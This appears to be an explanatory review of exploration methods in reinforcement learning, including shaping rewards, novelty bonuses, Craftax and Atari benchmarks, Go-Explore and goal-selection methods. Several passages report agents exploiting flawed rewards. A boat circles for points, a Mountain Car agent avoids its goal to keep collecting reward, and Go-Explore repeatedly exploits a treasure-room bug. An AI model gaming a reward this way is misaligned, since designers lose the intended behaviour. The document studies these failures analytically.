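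The researchers tested this in small simulated mazes. The guess helped a lot in a double corridor, where half of the states were irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. A task whose stages follow a fixed order, with no alternative paths, resembles the single corridor. The simulations also favoured the method, because the researchers made their guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors. Moderate errors made little difference in open grids, but in corridors, poor guesses along the only route to the goal slowed the agent considerably.

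### Keeping track of completed stages

A potential for a task with stages has to depend on which stages the agent has completed, but the current state may not include that information. For example, a mail-delivery robot can stand at the same spot in a corridor before and after collecting the mail. If its observation doesn't include the mail, any potential computed from the observation has the same value in both situations.

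A *reward machine* provides the missing memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) defines it as a small set of numbered conditions, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward function for each condition. In the mail example from *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the machine has two conditions. The robot receives no reward in the first, and collecting the mail moves the machine to the second. The agent sees the machine's condition along with its own observation, so it knows which stage it is in, and the reward no longer depends on anything the agent can't see.

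The machine can also provide potentials without further work by the designer. *Reward Machines* (2020) proposes treating the machine as a small environment and computing the value of each condition. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version that uses these values directly as potentials. For the DoorKey task, the conditions would be "no key", "key" and "door open", with a reward of 1 for the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The agent then gets no added reward when it advances (for picking up the key, 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0), but it gets a penalty for delay, which is 0.081 for every step without the key.

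These values treat each stage as a single step, even if the key is next to the agent and the door is 200 steps away. For this reason, *Reward Machines* limits the method to simple machines. The method also needs a reliable way to detect events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) handles unreliable detectors by having the agent track the probability that it is in each stage, with potentials assigned to those probabilities.

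### Potentials over everything the agent has seen

The original theorem doesn't cover novelty bonuses, because the same state earns a different bonus on the hundredth visit than on the first. Lidayan and colleagues get around this by enlarging the state to include everything the agent has observed since training began. Learning then becomes a planning problem in which the agent can act to gather information, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP).

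Their example is a caterpillar on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of providing 150 per step and otherwise provides nothing. Each move between the plants subtracts 5 units. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420. Going to the bush has an expected value of only 280 if the caterpillar stays there whatever it finds, but 600 if it returns to the weed when the bush has no food. The trip is worthwhile only because the caterpillar can act on what it learns.

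Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of any situation into two parts:

- The *value of opportunity* is what the agent could expect from its current position if it knew only what it knew at the start.
- The *value of information* is how much more it can expect because of what it has learned since.

A reward for approaching a known goal directs an agent to an opportunity, while a novelty bonus encourages it to gather information. If the bonus is based on prediction error, the agent may keep watching a television that shows random noise, because its prediction errors stay large even though the noise teaches it nothing useful.

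The designer can now replace Φ(s) with a potential Φ(h) that depends on the history h, such as the number of different states visited so far. The first theorem applies when training produces a learning algorithm, which then has to explore many new environments on its own. An added reward is guaranteed to leave the best such algorithm unchanged if and only if it is the change in a potential of this kind, with the usual discount. The proof uses the same cancelling sum. To test the theorem, Lidayan and colleagues trained agents to choose between two slot machines that paid out 10% and 90% of the time, with ten pulls per game. The worse machine sometimes pays first, and agents rewarded directly for pulling whichever machine paid first learned to stick with it too long. Using the number of these pulls as a potential instead sped up training, and the agents still reached the best strategy.

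The second theorem covers the more common case of learning a policy for one environment. In this case, history carries over between episodes, so the potential at the end of an episode is not zero, and the agent can gain reward by raising it. The theorem therefore requires a potential that never decreases and has an upper limit. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, after which no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from it. The best policy under the combined reward is then almost as good at the task as the true best policy. The guarantee does not apply before that point, so the added reward may still distract the agent earlier in training. The proof also assumes episodes of equal length. If an episode ends early, the agent must immediately receive the shaping rewards that the remaining steps would have brought.

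Lidayan and colleagues tried the idea on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to leave a valley by first backing up the opposite slope to build momentum. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They trained PPO agents with three shaping rewards based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

| Shaping reward | Safe? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Current distance, paid directly | No: the agent learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting | Only early in training |
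| Current distance as a potential on the state | Yes | No |
| Greatest distance so far as a potential on the history | Yes | Yes: the agent learned to reach the goal sooner |

The second reward may have failed because it penalised the car for rolling back down, which it has to do to gain speed. The third never penalises a temporary retreat, but it rewards the car only for breaking a record, which the car can do by luck long before it can do so again. The researchers therefore smoothed the record so that it rose gradually. Even so, the reward is permanently used up once collected, like the lifetime bonuses that lead to detachment.

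### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues give the agent its novelty bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtract them all. The deduction for each bonus grows with the time since the agent earned it, to cancel the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 earned 50 steps before the last one leads to a deduction of 0.1/0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.17. The discounted bonuses and deductions in every episode then add up to exactly zero. This keeps the best policy the same throughout training, as long as no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. ICM and RND both meet this condition.

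The bonuses affect the agent even though they always add up to zero, because the deduction that cancels them comes so late that the agent is slow to connect the two. Forbes and colleagues intend this delay, but it means the incentive to explore fades as the agent's value estimates improve. The large deduction on the last step can also teach the agent that the ends of episodes are bad, which is unhelpful if the goal is there. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus reduces this effect, and a more general version of the method lets the designer schedule deductions earlier. In tests on DoorKey and a cliff-walking task, the deductions kept the agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

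Lidayan and colleagues argue that repayment is wrong for rewards that represent information, because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. Their own method keeps that value, but its guarantee holds only late in training, and it needs a potential that never falls. Prediction error rises and falls, so a designer has to rework a bonus like ICM's before using it with their method, whereas repayment works with the bonus unchanged.

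### Limiting the bonus instead

Other methods keep the bonus in its ordinary form and control its size. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, start from a constraint: the agent may seek novelty only if it still earns as much task reward as the best policy would. Nobody knows how much that is, so their method, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it for comparison. The exploring policy maximises

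(1 + α) × task reward + novelty bonus

If it earns less task reward than the other policy, α rises and the task reward gets more weight. If it earns more, α falls and the bonus regains relative weight.

Across 61 Atari games, Chen and colleagues estimate that EIPO with an RND bonus has a 65% chance of outscoring PPO without a bonus, compared with 49% for ordinary RND. In most games α rose during training, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell and the agent explored more towards the end, which a fixed schedule for phasing out the bonus would have prevented. EIPO's gains were less consistent with ICM than with RND. EIPO also lacks a guarantee like those above, because the comparison policy may be far from the best. If neither policy has found the task reward, comparing them cannot show what the exploring policy is missing.

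A simpler safeguard is to set the weight of the bonus once, at the start. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) does this for a robot controlled by a pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot receives a task reward of 1 for success and an RND bonus whenever a situation is more novel than the recent average. The weight is chosen so that the novelty of an average episode is worth a tenth of one success, so an episode would have to be ten times as novel as usual to match the reward for success.

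The calibration depends on the starting value for the running average of novelty. Yardımcı replayed 900 stored episodes and found that, with a starting value taken from real data, the bonus dropped to 4–5% of the reward for a success after the first round, then settled at 8–9%. With a default starting value, the bonus was more than twice the reward for a success.

The first results, from November 2026, show no benefit for exploration. On 65 tasks that the robot had never solved in tests before training, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 training episodes with the bonus and 5 of 1,106 without it. The bonus may have helped the robot retain old skills. On ten tasks left out of training, the original model succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts, the model trained with the bonus in 75, and the model trained without it in 66. With only one training run of each kind, the difference between the two trained models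 could easily be due to chance.

### The task reward can still be wrong

Under all of these methods, policies are still evaluated by their task reward. In CoastRunners, the task reward was the game's score, and the boat scored well by circling in the lagoon. Adding a potential-based reward would not have changed how that policy ranked against others, and a well-chosen potential might have led the boat to the lagoon sooner. Similarly, under the self-driving rewards, crashing halfway to the destination scored higher than staying parked, and adding a potential for staying in lane would not have changed that. To prevent such behaviour, the designers would have had to change the task reward.

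## How much do novelty bonuses help in side-by-side tests?

Published scores are a poor guide to how much a novelty bonus helps, because a new bonus usually comes with a new learning algorithm and a longer training run. The agents that set records in Montezuma's Revenge trained on between 100 million and 90 billion frames. A fair test keeps the algorithm and amount of training fixed and changes only the bonus.

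### One learner, several bonuses

In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) ran a test like this on Atari games. They attached each bonus to Rainbow, a value-learning agent that combines several improvements to Q-learning, and trained every version for 200 million frames. The bonuses were pseudo-counts (with two density models), ICM and RND. For comparison, they trained Rainbow with *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes a random action. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames.

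Each bonus was tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, and the same settings were then used in the other games. The bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge, where the ε-greedy agent did badly and agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points and often more. The oldest method, pseudo-counts with the simple density model from 2016, reached about 5,000 points and did as well as the newer ones.

The bonuses did no better overall than ε-greedy in five other games that researchers usually class as hard to explore (Freeway, Gravitar, Solaris, Venture and Private Eye), and ε-greedy beat them by a wide margin in Gravitar. A method's score in Montezuma's Revenge was a poor predictor of its score in the other hard games. In easy games, such as Asterix and Space Invaders, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, and RND and ICM only matched ε-greedy.

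These results cast doubt on the label "hard to explore". The games got that label because DQN, an earlier value-learning agent, scored poorly in them with ε-greedy exploration. Rainbow also used ε-greedy exploration but kept up with the agents that had bonuses, so some of the difficulty must have been in learning from rewards the agent had already found. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that better credit assignment may explain progress that others had attributed to exploration.

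Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, found something similar in ten other Atari games from the same hard-exploration list, all with fairly frequent rewards. After 10 million steps, PPO scored lower with an entropy term than without one, even though the term only mildly encourages it to vary its actions.

The 2019 test was somewhat unfair to RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus formula, without the original paper's other techniques, such as carrying the bonus return over from one game to the next. They also trained for a tenth as long as Burda and colleagues had. The problem they identified affects comparisons between papers much more than comparisons within one. Burda and colleagues had trained the same PPO agent with and without RND for equally long, so their result is good evidence that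 the bonus helps in Montezuma's Revenge, but weak evidence about other games.

### A game with 67 milestones

An Atari game is much the same every time, so an agent can succeed by learning one route. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed *Craftax* as a harder test that researchers could still run on a single graphics processor (GPU). The game generates a new world for every episode. The player starts on the surface, gathers materials and makes tools, then goes down through eight more floors of monsters to a final boss. The player also has to eat, drink and sleep. One of the game's designers needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run for the first time, even with unlimited time to think before each move.

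The reward comes mainly from achievements, each of which counts once per episode. There are 67 by the most recent count (the 2024 paper gives 65), each worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum of 226. The agent also loses 0.1 points for each unit of health it loses and gains 0.1 for each unit it recovers.

Craftax extends Crafter, an earlier game with 22 achievements that was also meant to test exploration. Crafter's standard test allowed only a million steps. Matthews and colleagues rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster and trained a plain PPO agent on it for a billion steps, which took less than an hour. With a thousand times as much experience as the standard test allowed, the agent averaged 90% of the maximum reward.

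Craftax itself was harder. Matthews and colleagues trained five kinds of agent on it for a billion steps each: plain PPO, PPO with memory, and PPO with RND, ICM or E3B. None of the bonuses improved on PPO, and E3B lowered the reward significantly. Memory helped, mainly because agents that had it went into the dungeon more often. No agent made progress on the two hardest groups of achievements. The researchers suspect that the achievements already give reward often enough for PPO to learn from, so a bonus is mostly a distraction.

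E3B changed what the agents explored, but they didn't earn more reward overall. Its agents were the best at growing and eating a plant, perhaps the hardest achievement in the original Crafter and one that the agents with memory ignored entirely.

Longer training did not help much either. The agents with memory still seemed to be improving after a billion steps, but training them for 10 billion steps barely raised their score. These results alone could suggest that Craftax needed better exploration than any existing method could provide.

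### Exploring by expecting another try

Nishimori and colleagues tried a different approach, in which the agent explores without receiving any bonus. Their starting point is that exploration is only useful to an agent that will get another chance. They therefore judge a policy by the best of several tries:

J(π) = E[max(q(A₁), …, q(A_M))]

Here A₁ to A_M are M actions drawn independently from the policy in the same state, and q is each action's value. The average also runs over the agent's uncertainty about those values.

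Suppose exactly one of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and the agent is 75% sure it's the right-hand one. With one try, the agent should always press the right-hand button, and it succeeds 75% of the time. With two tries, always pressing the same button still succeeds only 75% of the time, because pressing a wrong button again gains nothing. If the agent instead presses the right-hand button with probability 0.75 on each try, at least one try succeeds 81% of the time. Once the agent knows which button gives the reward, it no longer has a reason to explore and should press only that button.

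An agent in the middle of a game usually cannot go back and try another action, so the practical version, RePPO, uses the agent's current value estimates to calculate how much an action improves on the others it might have drawn. The number of tries then doesn't have to be a whole number, and values of 1.2 to 1.4 worked best in MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games. RePPO outscored PPO on these games, whether PPO had an entropy term, an RND bonus or both.

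In Craftax, the differences were smaller. The table shows the average percentage of the maximum reward after a billion steps, over five training runs:

| Agent | Without entropy term | With entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.31 | 11.66 |
| PPO with RND | 9.62 | 11.68 |
| PPO that estimates a value for every action | 9.31 | 11.85 |
| RePPO, 1.2 tries | 11.87 | not tested |

Adding RND raised the score by 0.31 percentage points without the entropy term and by 0.02 with it. Both gains are well within the variation between runs. The entropy term, which is much simpler than RND, added more than two points. Without it, the PPO agents narrowed their choices to a few actions within the first tenth of training. RePPO avoided this without an entropy term, but it did no better than PPO with one.

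RePPO's gains may come mostly from varied actions. Nishimori and colleagues say its behaviour looked more like random variation than a sustained search for information, although their theory allows for both. At this stage of Craftax, continuing to try different actions seems to matter more than seeking out unfamiliar places. But all of these agents earned about an eighth of the maximum or less, so the comparison cannot show whether a novelty bonus would help an agent that had already reached the deeper floors, where new achievements are further apart.

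### From an eighth of the maximum to 71%

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) reports an agent that got much further. It earned 162 points in an episode, or 71% of the maximum. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to the fire realm, six levels below the surface. The agent learned from scratch over 20 billion steps, using PPO and an LSTM (a neural network with memory). Cornelisse's summary of the training method lists no novelty bonus.

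Cornelisse also measured how often an agent would unlock each achievement by chance, by running an untrained network for 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each. Waking up from sleep, placing a plant and making a wooden pickaxe were easy. The network placed a stone in about one episode in 100 and entered the dungeon in about one in 250. It never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

An achievement that never occurs in 1,000 episodes could still occur by luck in a longer run. Twenty billion steps amount to at least 2 million such episodes, enough for a one-in-100,000 event to happen about 20 times. Most of the 53 achievements are probably much rarer than that for an untrained network, because they require tools, armour or spells that it hardly ever has.

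But the agent learns as it trains, and Cornelisse asks which new achievements come within reach each time its policy improves. An agent that has learned to collect wood and make a pickaxe will come across stone far more often than a beginner. This is the advantage shown in the earlier calculation, where an agent rewarded for each stage needs luck for only one stage at a time.

Her result shows that an agent can get most of the way through Craftax with a standard learning algorithm, but not which of her changes was responsible. Her run was only twice as long as the 10-billion-step run from 2024, which had hardly improved on a 1-billion-step run, so the extra steps are unlikely to fully explain the improvement.

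### When the updates are the problem

Another possible explanation is that agents stop improving because of how they learn from their experience. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) studied agents that stall far below the best possible score. They found that some agents stalled because the policy changed too much in response to too little data. Researchers often attribute such stalls instead to poor exploration or to a neural network that has lost its ability to learn.

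PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy, then updates the policy repeatedly using that batch. Because the batch is only a sample, the direction of the updates is partly noise. Early in training, almost any rough improvement helps, but close to a good policy the remaining improvements are small, and noise can worsen the policy as fast as the signal improves it.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose an agent has to bring a number x to 0 by minimising x², and at each update it subtracts η times a noisy estimate of the slope. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, then x never settles. Its typical distance from 0 in the long run is

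σ √(η / (4(1 − η)))

The distance to the target is about 0.41σ when η is 0.4 and about 0.10σ when η is 0.04. Smaller steps therefore end up closer to the target but take longer to get there. Averaging each estimate over 100 times as much data would make both σ and the distance ten times smaller.

Beukman and colleagues tested whether PPO behaves like this on a simulated task in which one policy had to control 512 differently shaped robots. The stalled agents were still making large changes to their policies without improving. When the researchers restricted how far the policy could move in each round, these agents began to improve again at once, and they eventually did as well as agents trained with the stricter limit from the start. When the researchers loosened the limit for agents that were doing well, their performance dropped to the old plateau. Tuning the neural network's ordinary learning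 rate could not make up for a limit that was too loose.

The agents recovered without any new incentive to explore, which is strong evidence that exploration was not the obstacle in that task. Their recovery also suggests that when agents sometimes succeed but don't improve, the cause may be updates that are too large and too noisy, as well as the poor credit assignment discussed earlier. A researcher can check by restarting the agent with smaller updates.

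Running more copies of the environment at once helps by making each batch larger, and so less noisy, and by keeping the policy closer to an older version of itself while it trains on that batch. Beukman and colleagues recommend keeping the learning rate and the number of samples per training step fixed, and taking more training steps per batch. They applied this to Kinetix, an environment with a wide variety of 2D physics tasks. They report that the previous best agent stopped improving after about 5 billion environment steps, while theirs, with more than a million parallel environments, kept improving up to a trillion.

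The best update size also shrinks as the training budget grows. Settings tuned for a billion steps may therefore stall in a longer run, which could be why ten times as much training helped the 2024 Craftax agents so little. This is a guess, since the main experiments were on robots and Kinetix.

### Does scale replace exploration methods?

Novelty bonuses may have been a workaround for weak learning algorithms and short training runs. Plain PPO solved Crafter with a billion steps, and PPO with a memory solved most of Craftax with 20 billion. Several of the "hard exploration" games in Atari needed little exploration once the agents were better at learning. In Craftax, bonuses added almost nothing when tested against simple alternatives.

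Fast simulation made it possible to train for 20 billion steps in Craftax. At five steps a second, roughly the speed at which the game's designers play, that would take 127 years. At the speed that Matthews and colleagues reported in 2024, a single GPU could do it in about 20 hours. In *craftax.cu autocuda results*, the developer brycelelbach measured about 3 million training steps a second on newer hardware, which would cut the time to under two hours. Physical robots and slow simulators can't produce steps this quickly, so a method that finds the reward in a tenth of the steps may determine whether a project that relies on them is possible.

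Craftax also rewards progress at every stage, so its reward scheme already does much of what a novelty bonus is supposed to do. In early experiments, each achievement earned 1 point, and the agents learned to avoid the dungeon because they usually died soon after entering it. The designers then raised the rewards for harder achievements to make the risk worthwhile. Under the new rewards, the stronger agents killed fewer zombies as they improved, because zombies live only on the surface and the achievements underground were worth more.

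Montezuma's Revenge provides much less guidance of this kind, and a novelty bonus more than tripled PPO's score there over 2 billion frames. Better updates might have narrowed that gap, as they did elsewhere, but they could not have closed it for an agent that had never found a reward.

A version of Craftax that rewarded only defeating the final boss would be a harder test of scale. The boss is eight floors down, and Cornelisse's untrained network got down one floor in about one episode in 250. Even on the generous assumption that each further descent was no harder than the first, the network would make two descents in about one episode in 60,000 and three in about one in 16 million. It would get no reward for descending, so it would probably never reach the third floor down in the 2 million episodes that 20 billion steps allow.

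## Does it help to return to known states, set subgoals or learn a world model?

In a version of Craftax that rewards only defeating the boss, much of the difficulty comes from starting every episode on the surface. Suppose the untrained network, which gets down one floor in about 1 of every 250 episodes, could restart from the deepest floor it had reached. If all floors were equally hard, it would need about 250 attempts per floor, or about 2,000 for all eight.

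Go-Explore, an algorithm from Uber's AI laboratory, returns to known states and explores from there. Other methods give the agent subgoals or let it practise in a learned model of its environment. Each depends on something the designer or the environment has to supply.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore keeps an *archive* of the places it has reached, so it cannot lose track of a frontier (a failure called detachment). It returns to one of these places before trying anything new, so random actions cannot stop it from getting there (derailment). Almost every Atari frame is unique, so the program groups similar frames into *cells*. In the 2019 version from Uber, two frames share a cell if they look the same when shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey.

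The exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive. In the 2021 version, a cell's weight is 1/√(n + 1), where n counts earlier visits during exploration. A cell with 99 visits is a tenth as likely to come up as one with none.
2. Return to it. A simulator can load a saved copy of the game's state, so the return is instant and never fails.
3. Explore from it with 100 random actions. Each action has a 95% chance of repeating the previous one, which keeps the agent moving in one direction for a while.
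4. Update the archive. Every new cell goes in, along with the saved state, the score and the actions that led there. If the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new route replaces the old one.

This phase uses no neural network. It produces a list of button presses that works only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase, called robustification, uses these lists to train a policy that still works when the game varies randomly. Training follows Salimans and Chen's method, starting near the end of a successful route and gradually moving the starting point back. In the 2019 experiments, 40% of attempts to learn from a single route succeeded, compared with all five attempts that used ten routes each.

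The agent has to match a route's score but not its moves, so it can score higher than the route. In the 2021 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration phase averaged 24,758 points and the trained policies averaged 43,791.

### What the scores depend on

Go-Explore's average scores in Montezuma's Revenge vary by a factor of 40, depending on how it returns to cells and how it defines them:

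| Version | How it returns | What defines a cell | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Loads a saved state | Shrunken image | 43,763 |
| 2019 | Loads a saved state | Position, room, level, keys | 666,474 |
| 2021 | Loads a saved state | Shrunken image | 43,791 |
| 2021 | Loads a saved state | Position, room, level, keys | 1,731,645 |
| 2021 | Learned policy | Position, room, level, keys | 97,728 |

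For comparison, Ecoffet and colleagues report a best earlier score of 11,618 under the same test conditions and a human world record of 1.2 million. Every version in the table beats the earlier agents by a wide margin, but only the versions that use both saved states and hand-chosen cells score in the hundreds of thousands. The learned policy's score was still rising when training stopped, and Ecoffet and colleagues tested that policy only with hand-chosen cells.

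The choice of cells matters even more in Pitfall. With shrunken images as cells, the 2019 version visited 22 rooms and found no reward. Many situations in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions, and the image cells merged them. When the cells instead recorded the room number and the agent's position, the exploration phase reached all 255 rooms. The 2021 version adjusts the shrinking automatically as it explores. Without any knowledge of the game, its policies averaged 6,954 points, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

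Hand-chosen cells give the agent some of the information that a designer would otherwise put into milestone rewards. In the simulated robot task, where an arm has to put an object on a shelf, the cells recorded whether the gripper was touching the object, whether it was grasping it and whether the object was on the target shelf. The agent with a count-based bonus used the same cells but never found the task reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves within 20 million frames, and 198 of 200 training runs then produced a reliable policy. This comparison is good evidence that returning to known states helps in itself.

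Loading saved states requires a simulator, and researchers debated whether doing so made the comparison with other agents unfair. Uber replied that most reinforcement learning already takes place in simulators, so a method may as well use their features, provided that the final policy works under realistic conditions.

But a perfectly repeatable simulator can mislead the search. In Uber's example, an agent can cross a busy highway on foot or take a longer route over a bridge. If the traffic is identical after every restart, the search eventually finds a gap to run through. That route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive, even though no policy could follow it safely in real traffic.

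### The treasure room

Each level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, where the player can collect gems for a short time before the next level begins. Go-Explore found a sequence of actions that prevents the next level from starting. New gems worth 1,000 points each then keep appearing, and the agent can collect them indefinitely. Of Uber's 100 exploration runs with image cells, 57 solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route exploited this bug.

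The agent was maximising the task reward, the game's own score, with no added shaping reward or novelty bonus. Earlier agents had trained on the same score, but the best of them had finished the first level in only 10% of its runs, so they had little chance to find the bug. A flaw in the reward does no harm until the agent reaches states where it can exploit it. Better exploration lets the agent reach more of those states, much as larger networks allowed Pan and colleagues' agents to exploit faulty proxies that agents with smaller networks could not.

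The archive made exploitation even more likely, because Go-Explore keeps the highest-scoring route to each cell and so has to find a bug that raises the score only once. This is one bug in one game, so it doesn't tell us how common such flaws are. But it turned up in nearly nine out of ten runs that got far enough, although few people had known about it.

Uber removed the routes that used the bug before training any policies. Go-Explore makes this fairly easy, because the routes are recordings that people can inspect before a policy learns from them. Runs with hand-chosen cells spent less time on the bug because cell selection was weighted toward the highest level reached so far, which encouraged the agent to leave the treasure room.

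### Returning without saved states

A physical robot cannot load a saved state, so it has to travel back to it. Ecoffet and colleagues' policy-based version uses a *goal-conditioned policy*, which chooses actions based on the current state and a goal to reach. Such policies tend to fail when the goal is far away, so the agent follows the archived route one cell at a time, earning a reward of 1 for reaching each target cell and 3 for the last one. The program creates these milestone rewards from the agent's own experience. Once the agent reaches a cell, its goal moves further along the route, so it cannot collect the same reward repeatedly by going back and forth.

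A learned policy also helps the agent explore after it returns to a known state. The agent discovered about four times as many cells by giving its policy new goals as by acting at random, because it could reuse skills such as climbing a ladder.

### Learning from the wrong destination

Goal-conditioned policies also face sparse rewards, because an agent that never reaches its assigned goal gets no useful feedback. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced *hindsight relabelling*, which addresses this problem by changing the goal after the attempt.

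Suppose the agent in the DoorKey grid is told to reach the goal square, but wanders for 40 steps and ends up in front of the locked door. The agent failed to reach the goal square, but the episode would have been a success if the goal had been the door. The algorithm therefore also trains on a copy of the episode in which the assigned goal is the place the agent reached. It learns a value q(s, a, g) for taking action a in state s when the goal is g, so what it learns about reaching the door can help with nearby goals. Training on the copy requires a method like Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent took for another purpose.

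The designer has to define a set of possible goals and a test for whether a state meets one. This is easy for positions in a maze but harder for a goal such as driving considerately. Relabelling also teaches the agent only about states it has reached. If it has never picked up the key, no relabelled episode can have "hold the key" as its goal, and the agent may only get better at moving around the first room. It still needs a way to decide which goals to practise.

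### Which goal should the agent practise next?

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, look for goals that the agent can reach, that it has not yet mastered and that bring it closer to the final target. At the start of each episode, the agent chooses from the states it has already reached. It picks the state g with the highest value of

α [V(s₀, g) + β σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) [V(g, g*) + β σ(g, g*)]

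Here s₀ is the starting state and g* is the target. V(x, y) estimates the value of travelling from x to y, which is roughly minus the number of steps needed. The agent trains several networks to estimate V, and σ measures how much they disagree. The first bracket favours goals that are reachable but uncertain, and the second favours goals that seem close to the target. The algorithm adjusts α so that the agent reaches about half of the goals it sets itself. After reaching a goal, the agent acts at random until the episode ends.

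If α = 0.1 and we ignore the uncertainty terms, a state 20 steps from the start and 100 from the target scores −92. A second state, 60 steps from the start and 50 from the target, scores −51, and a third, 60 steps from the start and 150 from the target, scores −141. The agent chooses the second state because its score is highest. Without the second bracket, it would have no reason to prefer the second state to the third, since both are equally far from the start.

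This sense of direction matters most when there are many places to go. If each dimension of a maze has ten positions, a two-dimensional maze has 100 places and a six-dimensional one has a million. In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' tests, methods that ignored direction failed in mazes with more than three dimensions, while DISCOVER succeeded in up to six. Agents that relied on curiosity bonuses without choosing goals failed even on the easier versions of the tasks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of episodes DISCOVER needs grows in proportion to the distance to the target and does not depend on the size of the goal space.

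The agent has to estimate the distance to a target it has never reached, so the method depends on the value networks generalising correctly. In the tests, agents moved through mazes and pushed a cube with a robot arm, tasks in which nearby positions usually require similar behaviour. It is less clear how an agent that has only collected wood could estimate its distance from a diamond.

*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) uses a different rule to choose subgoals. Its agent, SIERL, first heads for a subgoal on the frontier of what it knows, then for the main goal. To find the frontier, it gives each state a familiarity of N/(N + 1), where N is the number of visits, and multiplies these values along a route. A route through ten states with nine visits each has a familiarity of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so its end stays on the frontier until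 the agent has practised the whole route. Among frontier states, the agent favours those it estimates to be easy to reach and to offer an easy route on to the goal, with some preference for states it has visited more often.

In narrow hallways that required an exact sequence of moves, SIERL matched novelty bonuses and found the goal in every training run. In a four-room grid, it did worse than novelty bonuses at reaching the main goal but was the best method at reaching arbitrary places, which could help if the task later changes. SIERL relies on exact visit counts, so it currently works only in environments with a limited number of distinct states.

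SUN, from Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, has no target and tries to cover everything within reach. It chooses the goal with the highest

V(s, g) / n(g)

where n(g) counts visits to places like g. V(s, g) is about γ raised to the number of steps needed to reach g, and it is zero if the agent can't get there. With γ = 0.99, a goal 10 steps away with 100 visits scores 0.009 and one 100 steps away with 5 visits scores 0.073. An unreachable goal scores zero however new it is. If V falls below its value at the time of choosing, the agent drops the goal and picks another, since it is probably moving away from the goal or has become trapped.

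Over the course of training, SUN typically covered 86% of the goal space. AdaGoal, which picks the goal for which its value estimates differ most, covered 79%, DISCOVER 74% and random behaviour 40%. The tests had no target, so Yang and colleagues ran DISCOVER without the part of its formula that steers it towards one. Its score here therefore does not contradict DISCOVER's own results. SUN was better at broad coverage, but that may be a poor use of time when the agent needs to reach only one distant place. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that SUN's counts are of little use when the observations are images.

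### Skills that last many steps

Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses one policy to choose what to do next and lower-level policies to do it. In its best-known form, each lower-level skill is an *option*, which consists of a policy and conditions for starting and stopping it. "Fetch the key" could be an option that starts anywhere in the first room and stops when the agent holds the key.

Options make a long task much shorter for the policy that chooses among them. If a task has six stages of 50 steps and the agent has a reliable option for each stage, it needs to make six decisions instead of 300. If it chooses at random, it gets all six right one time in 6⁶, or 46,656. But a large collection of skills can make exploration harder. If the agent has 30 options and only six are useful, the chance falls to one in 729 million.

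Either a designer or the agent has to decide which options to learn. A designer who knows the task's stages can list them, but this takes the same knowledge as writing milestone rewards. An agent that has to discover the stages itself faces the original exploration problem again, because it cannot practise opening the door until it has found the key. DISCOVER, SIERL and SUN choose goals from past experience, so they can focus practice at the edge of what the agent has reached but cannot propose a stage it has never encountered. Language models may have learned about such stages from text and can suggest them.

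### Practising in an imagined world

Dreamer, the agent that Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, learns to predict its environment and then practises on the predictions. It consists of three parts that train at the same time:

1. A *world model* compresses each observation into a short code. Given the agent's actions, it predicts the next codes, the rewards and whether the episode will continue.
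2. A *critic* estimates the return from each predicted state.
3. An *actor* chooses actions. It trains on imagined sequences of 16 steps that begin from situations in the agent's stored experience, and the critic's estimates stand in for rewards further ahead.

The agent still plays the real game to collect experience, and the actor chooses actions there without planning ahead. The world model lets the agent practise many times from each real situation. It also learns mainly by reconstructing what the agent observes, so it can learn how the environment works before the agent has found any reward. In tests on 14 tasks, removing learning from reconstruction hurt performance more than preventing rewards from shaping the model.

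Imagined rewards can be wrong, however. Hafner and colleagues found that an untrained network could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. They therefore set its initial predictions to zero.

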